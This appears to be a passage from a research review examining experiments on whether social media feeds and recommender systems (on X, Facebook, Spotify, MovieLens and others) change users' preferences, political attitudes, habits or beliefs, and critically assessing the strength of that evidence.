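| Outcome over one month | Average user | Fifth with the most toxic feeds beforehand | Fifth with the least toxic feeds beforehand |
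|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | Down 27%, from 19 | Down 49%, from 38 | Up by 3, from 10 |
| All posts viewed | Down 14% | Down 23% | No reduction |
| Toxic posts shared | Down 20% | Down 34% | No increase |

Time on the platform fell by 35%, from about seven hours a month to four and a half. The users who had seen the most toxic content reported spending more time on other apps. Users shared fewer toxic posts, but the number they shared fell by a smaller percentage than the number they saw, so their chance of sharing a toxic post they had seen rose by 18%. After the experiment, a survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups and was precise enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points.

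Kalra infers that the feed has little influence on what people like. If users had simply passed on a fixed proportion of whatever they saw, toxic sharing would have fallen by 27%, the same as toxic viewing. Instead, people partly made up for the change by sharing more of the toxic posts that still reached them. Users who had previously seen few toxic posts did not start sharing more of them when the feed supplied more. Kalra expresses this in a model in which

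s = q^θ × p^(1−θ).

Here s is the toxic proportion of the posts that a user shares, q is the toxic proportion of the feed, and p is the toxic proportion that the user would share based on taste alone. The number θ measures the feed's influence, from 0 (only taste matters) to 1 (only the feed matters). Kalra estimates θ at 0.16, so halving the toxic proportion of someone's feed would reduce the toxic proportion of what they share by only about a tenth.

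The data show that sharing does not closely follow the current feed, but the model assumes that preferences are fixed, with p constant over time. Kalra interprets θ as the extent to which users learn from the feed what is acceptable to share, which is a change in belief. The model has no separate term for a user slowly coming to enjoy toxic posts.

The model's estimates of people's tastes also come from what they shared in December 2022, when the algorithm was already choosing which posts they saw. The average user had joined that year. If months of personalized content had given someone a taste for abuse, the estimates would include it as if the person had always had it. If that taste then persisted under a random feed, it would look like evidence that the algorithm had little influence.

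The 18% rise in the sharing rate also doesn't necessarily mean that people went looking for toxic content. Only 0.004% of the posts that users shared came from searches. Someone who forwards one insulting joke to a WhatsApp group every evening might keep doing so with fewer jokes to choose from, which would raise their sharing rate. This would be a stable habit, but perhaps not a strong preference for toxic posts.

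One month is long enough to show how behaviour responds when the feed changes, but a new taste might take longer to develop or fade. The attitude survey is a longer test, because the random feeds continued until the end of 2023 and most of the interviews took place afterwards. But it measured political attitudes, such as views of other social groups, not which kinds of post people enjoyed. Many treated users had also cut back on TipTop or moved to other apps, which may have shown them similar material. The X experiment changed individual opinions by 4.7 to 7.4 percentage points, and the survey could have missed a change at the lower end of that range.

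### How a lasting effect stays hidden

An experiment that turns off a feed algorithm compares people who have just lost it with people who still have it. Both groups used it beforehand, so if it changed them and the change lasts, both will still show it at the end, and the difference between them will be close to zero. The result would be the same if the algorithm had never changed anyone.

Such an experiment can detect more of an effect that fades quickly. Suppose that years with an algorithmic feed had shifted people's opinions by 0.12 SD, the size of the effect at X, and that half of the remaining shift disappears each year without the algorithm. After three months, 84% of the shift would remain, and the two groups would differ by only 0.019 SD, less than the 0.03 SD limit that Cunningham gives for the Facebook experiments. If half of the remaining shift disappeared every month instead,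 the groups would differ by 0.105 SD after three months, which an experiment of that size would almost certainly detect. The null result on Facebook is therefore good evidence against a large effect that fades quickly, but weak evidence against a lasting one, which is the kind Russell's argument is mainly about.

Similarly, Matthew Gentzkow, who helped lead the six-week deactivation experiment in 2020, said in PsyPost's *Did access to Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election* that studying people who have left Facebook and Instagram for a few weeks is not the same as asking what the world would be like if neither platform had existed. He did not rule out that the platforms contribute to polarization over longer periods.

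Switching an algorithm on avoids this difficulty if the participants have not used it before. But such people are now rare on large platforms and may be unusual in other ways. An experimenter could instead recruit people as they open their first account, randomly assign them to different feeds and follow them for years. A new platform, or one about to introduce its first algorithm, could run such an experiment on all its users.

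### Whether the algorithm gained from the change

Russell's argument also requires that a change in preferences improve the algorithm's score and that training detect the improvement. None of the three experiments tested either condition.

The X experiment comes closest, since the same switch raised engagement and made opinions more conservative. But the algorithmic feed also contained more entertainment, and its posts had almost five times as many likes on average. Such content would raise engagement even if nobody's opinions changed. To find out whether the changed opinions themselves raised engagement, a researcher would have to show the same content to people whose opinions had changed and people whose opinions had not.

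Freitas-Groff's proposed experiment would test whether using a feed algorithm makes people more valuable to the platform. Gauthier and colleagues completed the first half by giving similar people different feeds for seven weeks. The second half would put both groups on a common feed and measure how often they click and how well a model predicts their clicks. The model would have to ignore each person's history, because otherwise it would do better with the people it had observed for longer. If the group that had used the algorithm clicked more or was easier to predict, the algorithm would have made that group more valuable to the platform.

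Kalra found that users spent 35% less time on TipTop without personalization, because the posts they saw suited them less. In Kalra's model, people view the most when the feed exactly matches their tastes. The model assumes that those tastes are fixed, which rules out Russell's mechanism, where an algorithm increases viewing by changing what people like.

The experiments also leave open why X's algorithm favours conservative posts. These posts may attract more engagement, or Elon Musk, who owns the platform, may prefer them. His ownership can't be the whole explanation, because Huszár and colleagues (2022) found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-wing content, years before he bought the company. A third possibility is that conservative posts change users in a way that later raises engagement, and that training has led the algorithm to promote them for this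 reason. To test this, a platform could randomly assign users to a myopic algorithm or a long-horizon one. If the third explanation is right, the long-horizon algorithm should change opinions more, and should then get more engagement from the people whose opinions it changed, even when they see the same posts as everyone else.

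## Experiments that re-rank political content

Turning a feed algorithm off changes many things at once, including the topics people see, the tone of the posts and the time people spend reading. If opinions stay the same, it is hard to tell whether any one of these changes could have affected them on its own. Other experiments leave the algorithm running and move particular kinds of post up or down, so researchers know roughly how much of that content each group saw. Two such experiments around the 2024 US presidential election slightly changed how people felt about the political parties. Two earlier ones on Facebook found no change.

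### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, re-ordered participants' X feeds without the company's help. They had participants install a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

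In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans completed the study, each taking part for ten days. All identified as Democrats or Republicans and had feeds that were at least 5% political. Their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the remaining seven, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed for about half of its 727 participants, and a second added extra hostile posts for about half of its 529. The table compares each treated group with its own control group, with all feelings measured on scales from 0 to 100.

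| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | Down 91% | Up 23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | Up 2.1 (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) | Down 2.5 (0.2 to 4.8) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | Up 3.2 | Down 2.6 |
| Anger while scrolling | Down 5.1 | Up 5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | Down 3.7 | Up 4.4 |

The effect on warmth did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

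The two treatments shifted warmth by almost the same amount, although the first changed the number of hostile posts people saw much more. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the roughly 158 posts that participants saw each day, or about 17. The first treatment removed about 15 hostile posts a day, and the second added about 4. The added posts, which came from other participants' feeds, may have been more striking than the ones people usually saw. The intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ several-fold. The experiments provide much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size per post.

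Piccardi and colleagues note that Americans' feelings towards the other party have taken about three years to cool by a similar amount. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the national change has lasted, whereas the researchers measured the effect of their experiment only a day after it ended. The changes in anger and sadness had already disappeared by the final survey.

### Five rankers on three platforms

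In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the same technique to more people for longer. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, picked three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of five groups of about 1,400 people each. A control group about twice that size kept the platforms' own rankings.

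The index of affective polarization used here combines warmth towards each party with comfort at having friends from it. The table shows the effect on this index and on daily minutes of use. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
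| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a liberal sceptical of immigration | −0.020 | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
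| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

The main result compares everyone who had any of the five rankers with the control group. Stray and colleagues had committed in advance to pooling the rankers, which makes a small effect easier to detect. The pooled comparison can show whether changes of this general kind reduce polarization, but not which ones do. The pooled effect was a 0.027 SD reduction in polarization.

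The evidence for this fall is not strong. The p-value is about 0.02, but the study had ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. All five estimates are in the same direction, but they share a control group, so a chance rise in that group's polarization would lower all five.

On the 100-degree scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, just short of significance at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the X experiment, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party. In the longer experiment, people seem to have warmed a little to the other party and cooled a little towards their own, though neither change was significant by itself.

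The rankers had no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party and support for political violence. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that received added news or challenges to stereotypes. The rankers for those groups inserted posts from accounts that participants had not chosen to follow.

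Many participants dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January. Similar proportions of the treated and control groups completed the later surveys, which makes the comparison fairer. But people who keep an extension for months for two $5 payments may not be typical users.

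The extension also worked only in a desktop browser. It recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes of use a day across the three platforms, but more than half of the participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. The extension therefore left most of what many of them saw unchanged. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones, because people would also post differently. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

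The longer experiment offers some evidence on whether small influences add up, as Russell argued they would. If the shift of about two degrees in the week-long X intervention had continued at the same rate, it would have passed 30 degrees within four months. Most participants in the longer experiment had used an altered feed for three to four months by the final survey, and the total shift was about 1.5 degrees. The comparison is rough because their intervention was weaker and involved different content, but it suggests that the effect levels off. Stray and colleagues also think the effect had settled by the time they measured it, because users usually take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm.

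### Why the Facebook experiments found no change

The collaboration between academics and Meta that tested chronological feeds in 2020 also tried two narrower changes during the same election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of them, an experiment with 23,377 users. For the treated group, Facebook demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that appeared to share the user's politics. Over three months, such sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the content that replaced them came from politically neutral or mixed sources.

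The treated users also saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. They became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, much as TipTop's users became more likely to share the toxic posts they saw. Their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

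The other experiment removed reshared posts. Andrew Guess described the results to Grossmann (2023) in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* People spent less time on Facebook and saw less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about recent news, but the researchers detected no change in their attitudes. Guess explained that most political news on Facebook arrives through reshares, and that more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

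These results conflict less with the later ones than they seem to. The pooled effect in the 2024 experiment was 0.027 SD, while Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. Even Cunningham's tighter limit for the Facebook experiments, 0.03 SD, does not rule out an effect as small as the 2024 one.

Political content also made up a smaller share of feeds on Facebook, about 7% for the median user in 2020, compared with an average of 32% among participants in the X experiment. About a third of the political posts on X counted as hostile. If the same were true of Facebook, hostile political posts would have made up little more than 2% of a typical feed, and removing all of them would still have been a much smaller change than the one on X. Guess added that Facebook provides only a fraction of the information people receive, alongside television, podcasts and conversation.

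Another explanation is that the Facebook experiments changed the wrong content. Demoting like-minded sources affects a friend's holiday photographs as much as their political insults. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Walter Quattrociocchi argued that changing people's ideological exposure often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect. Of the two bridging rankers, only the one that also demoted toxic posts had a significant effect, which fits this explanation. But the two rankers' results were not statistically distinguishable, and Add News reduced polarization by about as much without removing anything. Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but did not change feelings towards the parties. Incivility is a broader category than partisan hostility,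 so that result weakens the explanation without refuting it.

Timing may also matter. Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* reports that the X experiment coincided with Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The Facebook experiments also took place during a tense election, but Meta was then making emergency changes to its algorithm, which affected the control groups. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, warn that findings about one platform or year may not apply to another.

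The choice of outcomes explains only part of the difference. The 2024 experiments mainly changed feelings, which may respond more readily than ideology or opinions of candidates. But the Facebook experiments also measured feelings towards the parties, and Gauthier and colleagues found the opposite pattern on X, where the algorithm changed some political opinions but not affective polarization. Low doses and limited precision are probably the main reasons for the null results on Facebook, though no experiment has varied the dose on both platforms in the same year.

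### What people react to and what they like

An algorithm that promotes engaging posts may show people hostile ones even if these make them angry and sad, because engagement is a poor guide to what people like. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, then asked participants about both sets in random order. The algorithm amplified angry, partisan tweets that were hostile to the other side, and users did not like them.

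Each participant judged both sets of tweets in the same sitting, so the difference comes from the tweets, not from a change in the person. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* discusses two possible reasons for the amplification. People may pay special attention to moral, emotional and in-group information because doing so was once useful. An algorithm that learns from impulsive behaviour, such as lingering on a tweet, may also learn people's impulses better than their considered judgements. In both cases, the algorithm exploits tendencies that people already have.

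Replies may help explain why X's feed clashed with users' stated values. The study that found this clash followed 715 Americans in the autumn of 2024. Replies were only 6.8% of their interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn disproportionately from them, and people often replied to posts they disagreed with, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the model that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait". He said the company had since given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

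Bier gave no data, but if he is right, X greatly reduced ragebait by changing how its algorithm scored an immediate reaction. That would favour reallyeli's explanation of extreme content over Russell's, because a system that promoted ragebait for its long-term effect on users would not depend so heavily on one prediction about the next reply.

William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats on the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for two months around the 2024 election (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, *Detox for Social Media*). One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and the third limited the influence of extreme users. After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one (Kellogg Insight, *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*). The researchers had built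 the engagement algorithm for the study, so it had not already been shaping its users for years. The third feed reduced toxic political content without making people's overall experience worse (Northwestern University, 2026).

### Whether polarizing people pays

In the experiments on X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the researchers decided in advance which way to push people. Their software scored posts for hostility, compassion or surprise and did not learn from how participants' feelings changed. The results are evidence that the choice of content can influence people, but not that a platform's algorithm has learned to choose content for that effect.

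The change in warmth may also come from changed beliefs rather than changed preferences. The Challenging Stereotypes ranker was designed to correct the belief that opponents are more extreme than they are.

Training an algorithm on engagement would push it to polarize people only if polarizing them raises engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that showing people more or less hostile content had no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts. The point estimates for likes and reposts rose with more hostile content and fell with less. For example, people shown extra hostile posts liked 5.5% of posts, compared with 4.5% in the control group. A larger study might confirm a small difference. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo,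 told Science Media Centre Spain that the link between problematic content and engagement gives platforms a powerful incentive not to reduce polarization, but these data don't establish that link.

Stray and colleagues report that, in the longer experiment, the rankers reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. They present these as averages for all five rankers, but the figures are almost identical to those they give for the two bridging rankers combined, which suggests a mistake. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a fall of 0.12 minutes on Reddit and a rise of 0.13 minutes on X, which is less than half the reported increase.

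The two rankers that significantly reduced polarization hardly changed the total time people spent on the three platforms. The one that demoted toxic posts reduced it by an estimated 0.06 minutes a day, from an average of about 8.5. The margin of error runs from a loss of 4%, which would matter to a company, to a gain of nearly 3%. However, Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment, by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, in which toxic content increased engagement.

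Any rise in use counts against the idea that platforms have already found the most engaging feed. If X's algorithm had maximized the time people spent on its website, no outside change to the feed could have increased that time. The algorithm may have been optimized for something else, such as replies, or may have maximized time poorly. A system that misses such an immediate gain is less likely to have found a subtler one that depends on slowly changing its users, although a firm could miss the first and still find the second by accident through A/B tests.

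As in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, these figures do not separate the immediate appeal of the posts from any gain from changing people. Daily records from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could help, because a feed changes what people see immediately but changes their feelings more slowly. If polarized users are worth more to a platform, the groups whose polarization fell should have used the platforms less each month relative to the control group. The published averages would not show such a trend.

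## Experiments on taste in music, film and podcasts

Taste in entertainment should be easier to study than political opinion, because it depends less on the news and because people choose songs and programmes every day, with little at stake. But most of the experiments measured something other than taste. Some recorded what people chose while they were receiving different recommendations, and others asked what people expected of films they had not seen. Few asked how much people liked an item after trying it.

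### Ratings that follow the prediction

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues measured stated liking in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). Participants saw a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, and rated a television programme straight after watching it. When the researchers raised or lowered the prediction, participants' ratings moved in the same direction. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a review of this and later work, the group estimates that ratings move by about 0.35 stars for each star added to or taken from the prediction. The effect also occurs with films, songs and jokes.

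Psychologists call a similar effect anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a given number, then estimated the percentage. Those given a higher number made higher estimates. One explanation is that people who are unsure start from the number in front of them and stop adjusting at the first plausible answer. This explanation works less well for a programme someone has just watched, since they should know whether they enjoyed it. In the 2013 experiments, the effect also depended on how reliable the recommender seemed, so people may treat the prediction as evidence of the programme's quality as well as being drawn towards a number.

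The displayed predictions also affected how much people would pay. In later experiments, participants had to listen to part of a song and then name a price for it between 0 and 99 cents. Adding one star to the displayed prediction raised that price by almost 20%. Participants can't just have been copying the displayed rating, because they answered in cents rather than stars.

Even so, these results do not show a change in preference, because the displayed prediction is itself information. To test whether people's taste had changed, the researchers would have to hide the prediction and offer the same people the same songs weeks later. Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has tested whether the effect lasts even a day. They also found no detectable effect when they showed people a list of recommended items without ratings. Many feeds show no predicted ratings, so this kind of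 anchoring probably matters little in those feeds.

When a platform shows predictions, the ratings it collects partly reflect those predictions. Suppose viewers would give a programme 3 stars without seeing a prediction, and the system predicts 5. If the 0.35 figure holds over this range, they report 3.7. The system's error appears to be 1.3 stars instead of 2, so the engineers overestimate its accuracy. If they refit the model to these ratings alone, it next predicts 3.7, viewers report about 3.2, and the predictions move back towards 3. This is Hardt's retraining model with a feedback of 0.35, which is weak enough for the error to shrink each round. A system that keeps old ratings in its training data would correct itself more slowly. A seller who inflated a prediction would also receive inflated ratings from real customers until the prediction was corrected.

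Adomavicius and colleagues tried seven ways of displaying predictions. Graphical displays reduced the bias compared with numbers, but no design removed it.

### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) compared the choices of people who were shown different podcasts. The experiment covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries, none of whom had ever played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in the spring of 2019, their home screens had a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" with ten suggestions. In the treated group, a neural network chose the suggestions based mainly on each user's music history. The control group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country.

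Personalized suggestions raised the number of podcast streams by 28.90%. The whole increase came from people who would otherwise have played none. The number of users who played at least one podcast rose by 36%, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

To measure the variety of each person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy. If s is the share of a person's streams in a category, such as comedy or true crime, their score is

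H = −Σ s ln s,

where the sum runs over 13 categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their listening equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average score was 11.51% lower in the treated group.

This comparison is not strictly causal, because the treatment affected who became a listener. Suppose 100 people would listen under either system, with an average score of 0.6, and personalization brings in 36 new listeners with an average of 0.3. The group's average falls to 0.52, a drop of 13%, although nobody's listening has become narrower. Including everyone doesn't solve the problem, since people who play nothing also score 0. When everyone in the experiment is included, personalization raised the average score by 21%.

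Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and found that their scores fell by 0.070. That supports a real narrowing, but the researchers could not observe directly who these people were, so they inferred it from age, gender and account age, and assumed that no other relevant differences remained. Spotify also divides each stream equally between a podcast's category tags, so a single play scores 0.69 if the show has two tags and 0 if it has one. The new listeners played only about 1.5 podcasts each, so some of the apparent narrowing may reflect how creators labelled their shows.

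Variety across listeners, measured by how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix, rose by 5.96%. This is not surprising, since the control system showed everyone in the same demographic group the same ten suggestions. An earlier field experiment by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar found the opposite. Recommendations reduced variety across users and either increased individual variety or left it unchanged. The two studies used different algorithms, and Lee and Hosanagar measured variety by counting individual products rather than categories.

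Ashton Anderson and colleagues found in 2020 that Spotify users with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. If variety causes these differences, a long-horizon recommender would be rewarded for broadening people's listening, even if a myopic one narrowed it.

The result that looks most like a change in taste came from outside the home screen, the only part of the app that the experiment changed. Treated users played 10.47% more podcasts from other places, such as search and their personal library. Among people who played podcasts from those places, the treated group's variety score was 3.31% lower. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalized recommendations may therefore affect users' preferences. A simpler possible explanation is that users discovered a podcast on the home screen, then found the next episode through search or followed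 the show and played it from their library. The number of podcasts that users followed rose by 51%. People who return to a show have learned that it exists and that they enjoy it, but they may have had the taste for it all along.

### What people expect of a film

In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) examined this kind of learning in an experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. The site does not sell or show films, so it has no commercial reason to favour one over another. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted the user would like most and randomly divided them into three groups of 250 with similar predicted ratings. The site could recommend films from the first group. It did not recommend films from the second group, but showed users the titles and posters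 of some of them in surveys. The third group was a control, and its films appeared in neither the recommendations nor the surveys.

The surveys asked users what rating they expected to give each film and how certain they were. The experiment ran for about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 people. They watched 1.2% of the control films. Making people aware of a film by showing it in a survey raised this share by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points.

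Beliefs help explain the difference. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about. When they were uncertain about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. It also raised, by 4.5 percentage points from a baseline of 1.2%, the chance that they opened the film's details page, while the survey did not. A revised version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced users.

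The experiment did not vary beliefs separately from recommendations, so it can't show exactly how much of the extra viewing was caused by changes in beliefs. Prominence may account for some of it, because a poster in a survey has no link to further details and may attract less attention than the same poster at the top of the home page. But the evidence that recommendations changed beliefs is direct, because the researchers asked about similar films that the site had not recommended.

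Aridor and colleagues also found that watching a film made people more certain about similar films, but that a recommendation alone did not. A viewer who enjoys *John Wick*, for example, learns something about *The Equalizer*. This could look like a growing taste for thrillers. Someone watches one thriller because it was recommended, becomes more certain about others, and watches more of them. Their viewing history would change even if they would always have enjoyed thrillers.

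### Weeks of unfamiliar music

Repeated listening might make people like music they did not like before. People come to prefer things they encounter repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect, and listeners tend to favour familiar music. Two longer studies looked for such changes in taste among people who had received recommendations for several weeks.

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not regularly listen to electronic music. After a month without sessions, participants heard a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks. One group heard a different genre in each of the 20 sessions, and the other heard only trance. The researchers questioned participants again after another month without sessions. They analysed data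 from 94 participants.

The main measure of openness, scored from 0 to 5, asked whether people would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music at various frequencies, from once a month to every day. Scores rose slightly during the month of listening, but after correction for multiple tests the p-value was 0.10, and 0.16 a month later. The level of variety made no detectable difference. An earlier version of the paper (2022) gave the first p-value as 0.05 and concluded that openness decays rapidly when exposure stops. The corrected figures don't clearly show a rise or a decay.

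The design also limits what the study could find. Every participant heard electronic music, so there was no comparison group to show how openness would have changed without it. Many participants were already open to the genre, with a median starting score of 4, which left little room for openness to increase. Willingness to listen is also not quite the same as liking. Participants rated the music after each session, but the two groups heard different tracks, so a difference in their ratings could come from the music or the listeners. Playing everyone the same unfamiliar tracks before and after the month would have measured liking more directly.

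Beliefs about the genre changed more clearly. Before the sessions, 79% of the varied-music group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. Afterward only about half disagreed, and the change was still there a month later. The trance group's opinions hardly changed. People who heard varied music were also more likely to open the playlist of full tracks, sometimes even after a session they disliked. Curiosity about unfamiliar music can therefore lead people to listen to more of it before they like it.

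In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022), participants chose a new genre to explore and received a playlist from it. Some got songs close to their existing taste, and others got songs more typical of the genre. A week later, participants could use a slider to set the balance between the two for their next playlist. Those who had started with typical songs set the slider a little further from their existing taste. This difference faded in later sessions as participants tried different settings.

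After six weeks, the songs that participants played most on Spotify had moved slightly closer to their chosen genre, but there was no comparison group without the tool. The researchers had also saved the playlists to participants' Spotify accounts and asked them to listen. Playing those songs could by itself change a person's most-played tracks, whether or not the person liked them. The shift was smaller among people who used Spotify almost every day, which fits this explanation, because the assigned songs would make up less of their listening. It was larger among people whose first playlist was more typical of the genre. That playlist was assigned at random, so it probably caused the difference, but its songs were also closer to the genre, so playing them could have produced the larger shift without a change in taste.

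### Habits and learned inattention

People's choices can also change for reasons that have little to do with liking. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested habit formation in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments ended, the group still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the first three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three.

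About a third of the effect therefore remained after the payments stopped, and about a fifth remained in the last period. Both groups had access to the apps throughout, so the participants' behaviour had changed. They may have had a weaker habit of reaching for the phone rather than a weaker taste for the content. In the same experiment, people who could limit their own future use chose to do so, and the limits reduced it substantially. Many participants evidently used the apps more than they wanted to. A system rewarded for time spent could earn more reward by strengthening such a habit, even if users didn't enjoy the content any more.

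*Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, describes a different kind of learning that Google found in search advertising. The researchers showed two randomly chosen groups of users different adverts for a period, then showed both groups the same adverts and compared how often they clicked. Because the adverts were now the same, any difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned earlier. Users who had seen poor adverts became less likely to click on adverts in general, which the researchers call ads blindness, while those who had seen good adverts became more likely to click.

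The simplest explanation is that users' beliefs changed as they learned whether the adverts were worth their attention. Nothing suggests that they came to like advertising itself more or less.

Google then used these measurements to change its system. Hohnhold and colleagues built a model that predicted long-term effects on users from short experiments. The company gave more weight to quality in its advertising auction and halved the number of adverts in mobile search. Google had detected that its system changed people's future behaviour, and it optimized with that change in mind. This contradicts Freitas-Groff's expectation that noise would hide such gains, at least for a company with Google's data. But engineers made the discovery, not the learning algorithm, and Google profited by showing better adverts rather than by making people more predictable.

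### Choosing from the same menu again

Google's comparison is a common-menu test, in which people who have had different recommendations later choose from the same items. For the test to work, the experimenters must stop the recommender from using the groups' different histories, or it will keep giving them different menus. For example, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a recommender that appears to have learned from users' responses to a celebrity campaign and adjusted what it served them afterwards.

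The nearest equivalent for entertainment is the follow-up to the Spotify experiment, in which Holtz and colleagues tracked listening for eleven weeks after the experiment ended. The two groups then saw podcasts on the home screen about equally often. The differences between them in streams, individual variety and variety across listeners quickly became much smaller, and some disappeared. The same happened to the differences in listening from search and the library, which had looked like the best evidence of changed preferences. In their appendix, they conclude that brief exposure to personalized suggestions does not affect long-term listening.

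The follow-up was an imperfect test because Spotify removed the shelf for a few weeks and then introduced the personalized version for everyone, including the former control group. Any convergence after that could mean that the control group had caught up. But the differences had already begun to shrink while the shelf was absent, when both groups were seeing far fewer podcasts. Some of that early narrowing may have happened because people forgot about podcasts when the app stopped promoting them. The original exposure was also slight, lasting two weeks at most and ending as soon as the user played or followed any podcast. The shelf's suggestions stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not include the repeated feedback between listener and recommender that concerns Russell.

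On this evidence, most of the apparent change in podcast taste disappeared once the groups were treated equally. The early effect of the starting playlist in Liang and Willemsen's study also faded, although its participants chose their own settings rather than facing one fixed menu. The larger lasting effects, on phone use and responses to adverts, seem to be changes in habits and beliefs. None of these studies rules out a slow change in taste over years of personalized recommendations. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes the evidence on loops that reinforce preferences as mixed and inconclusive.

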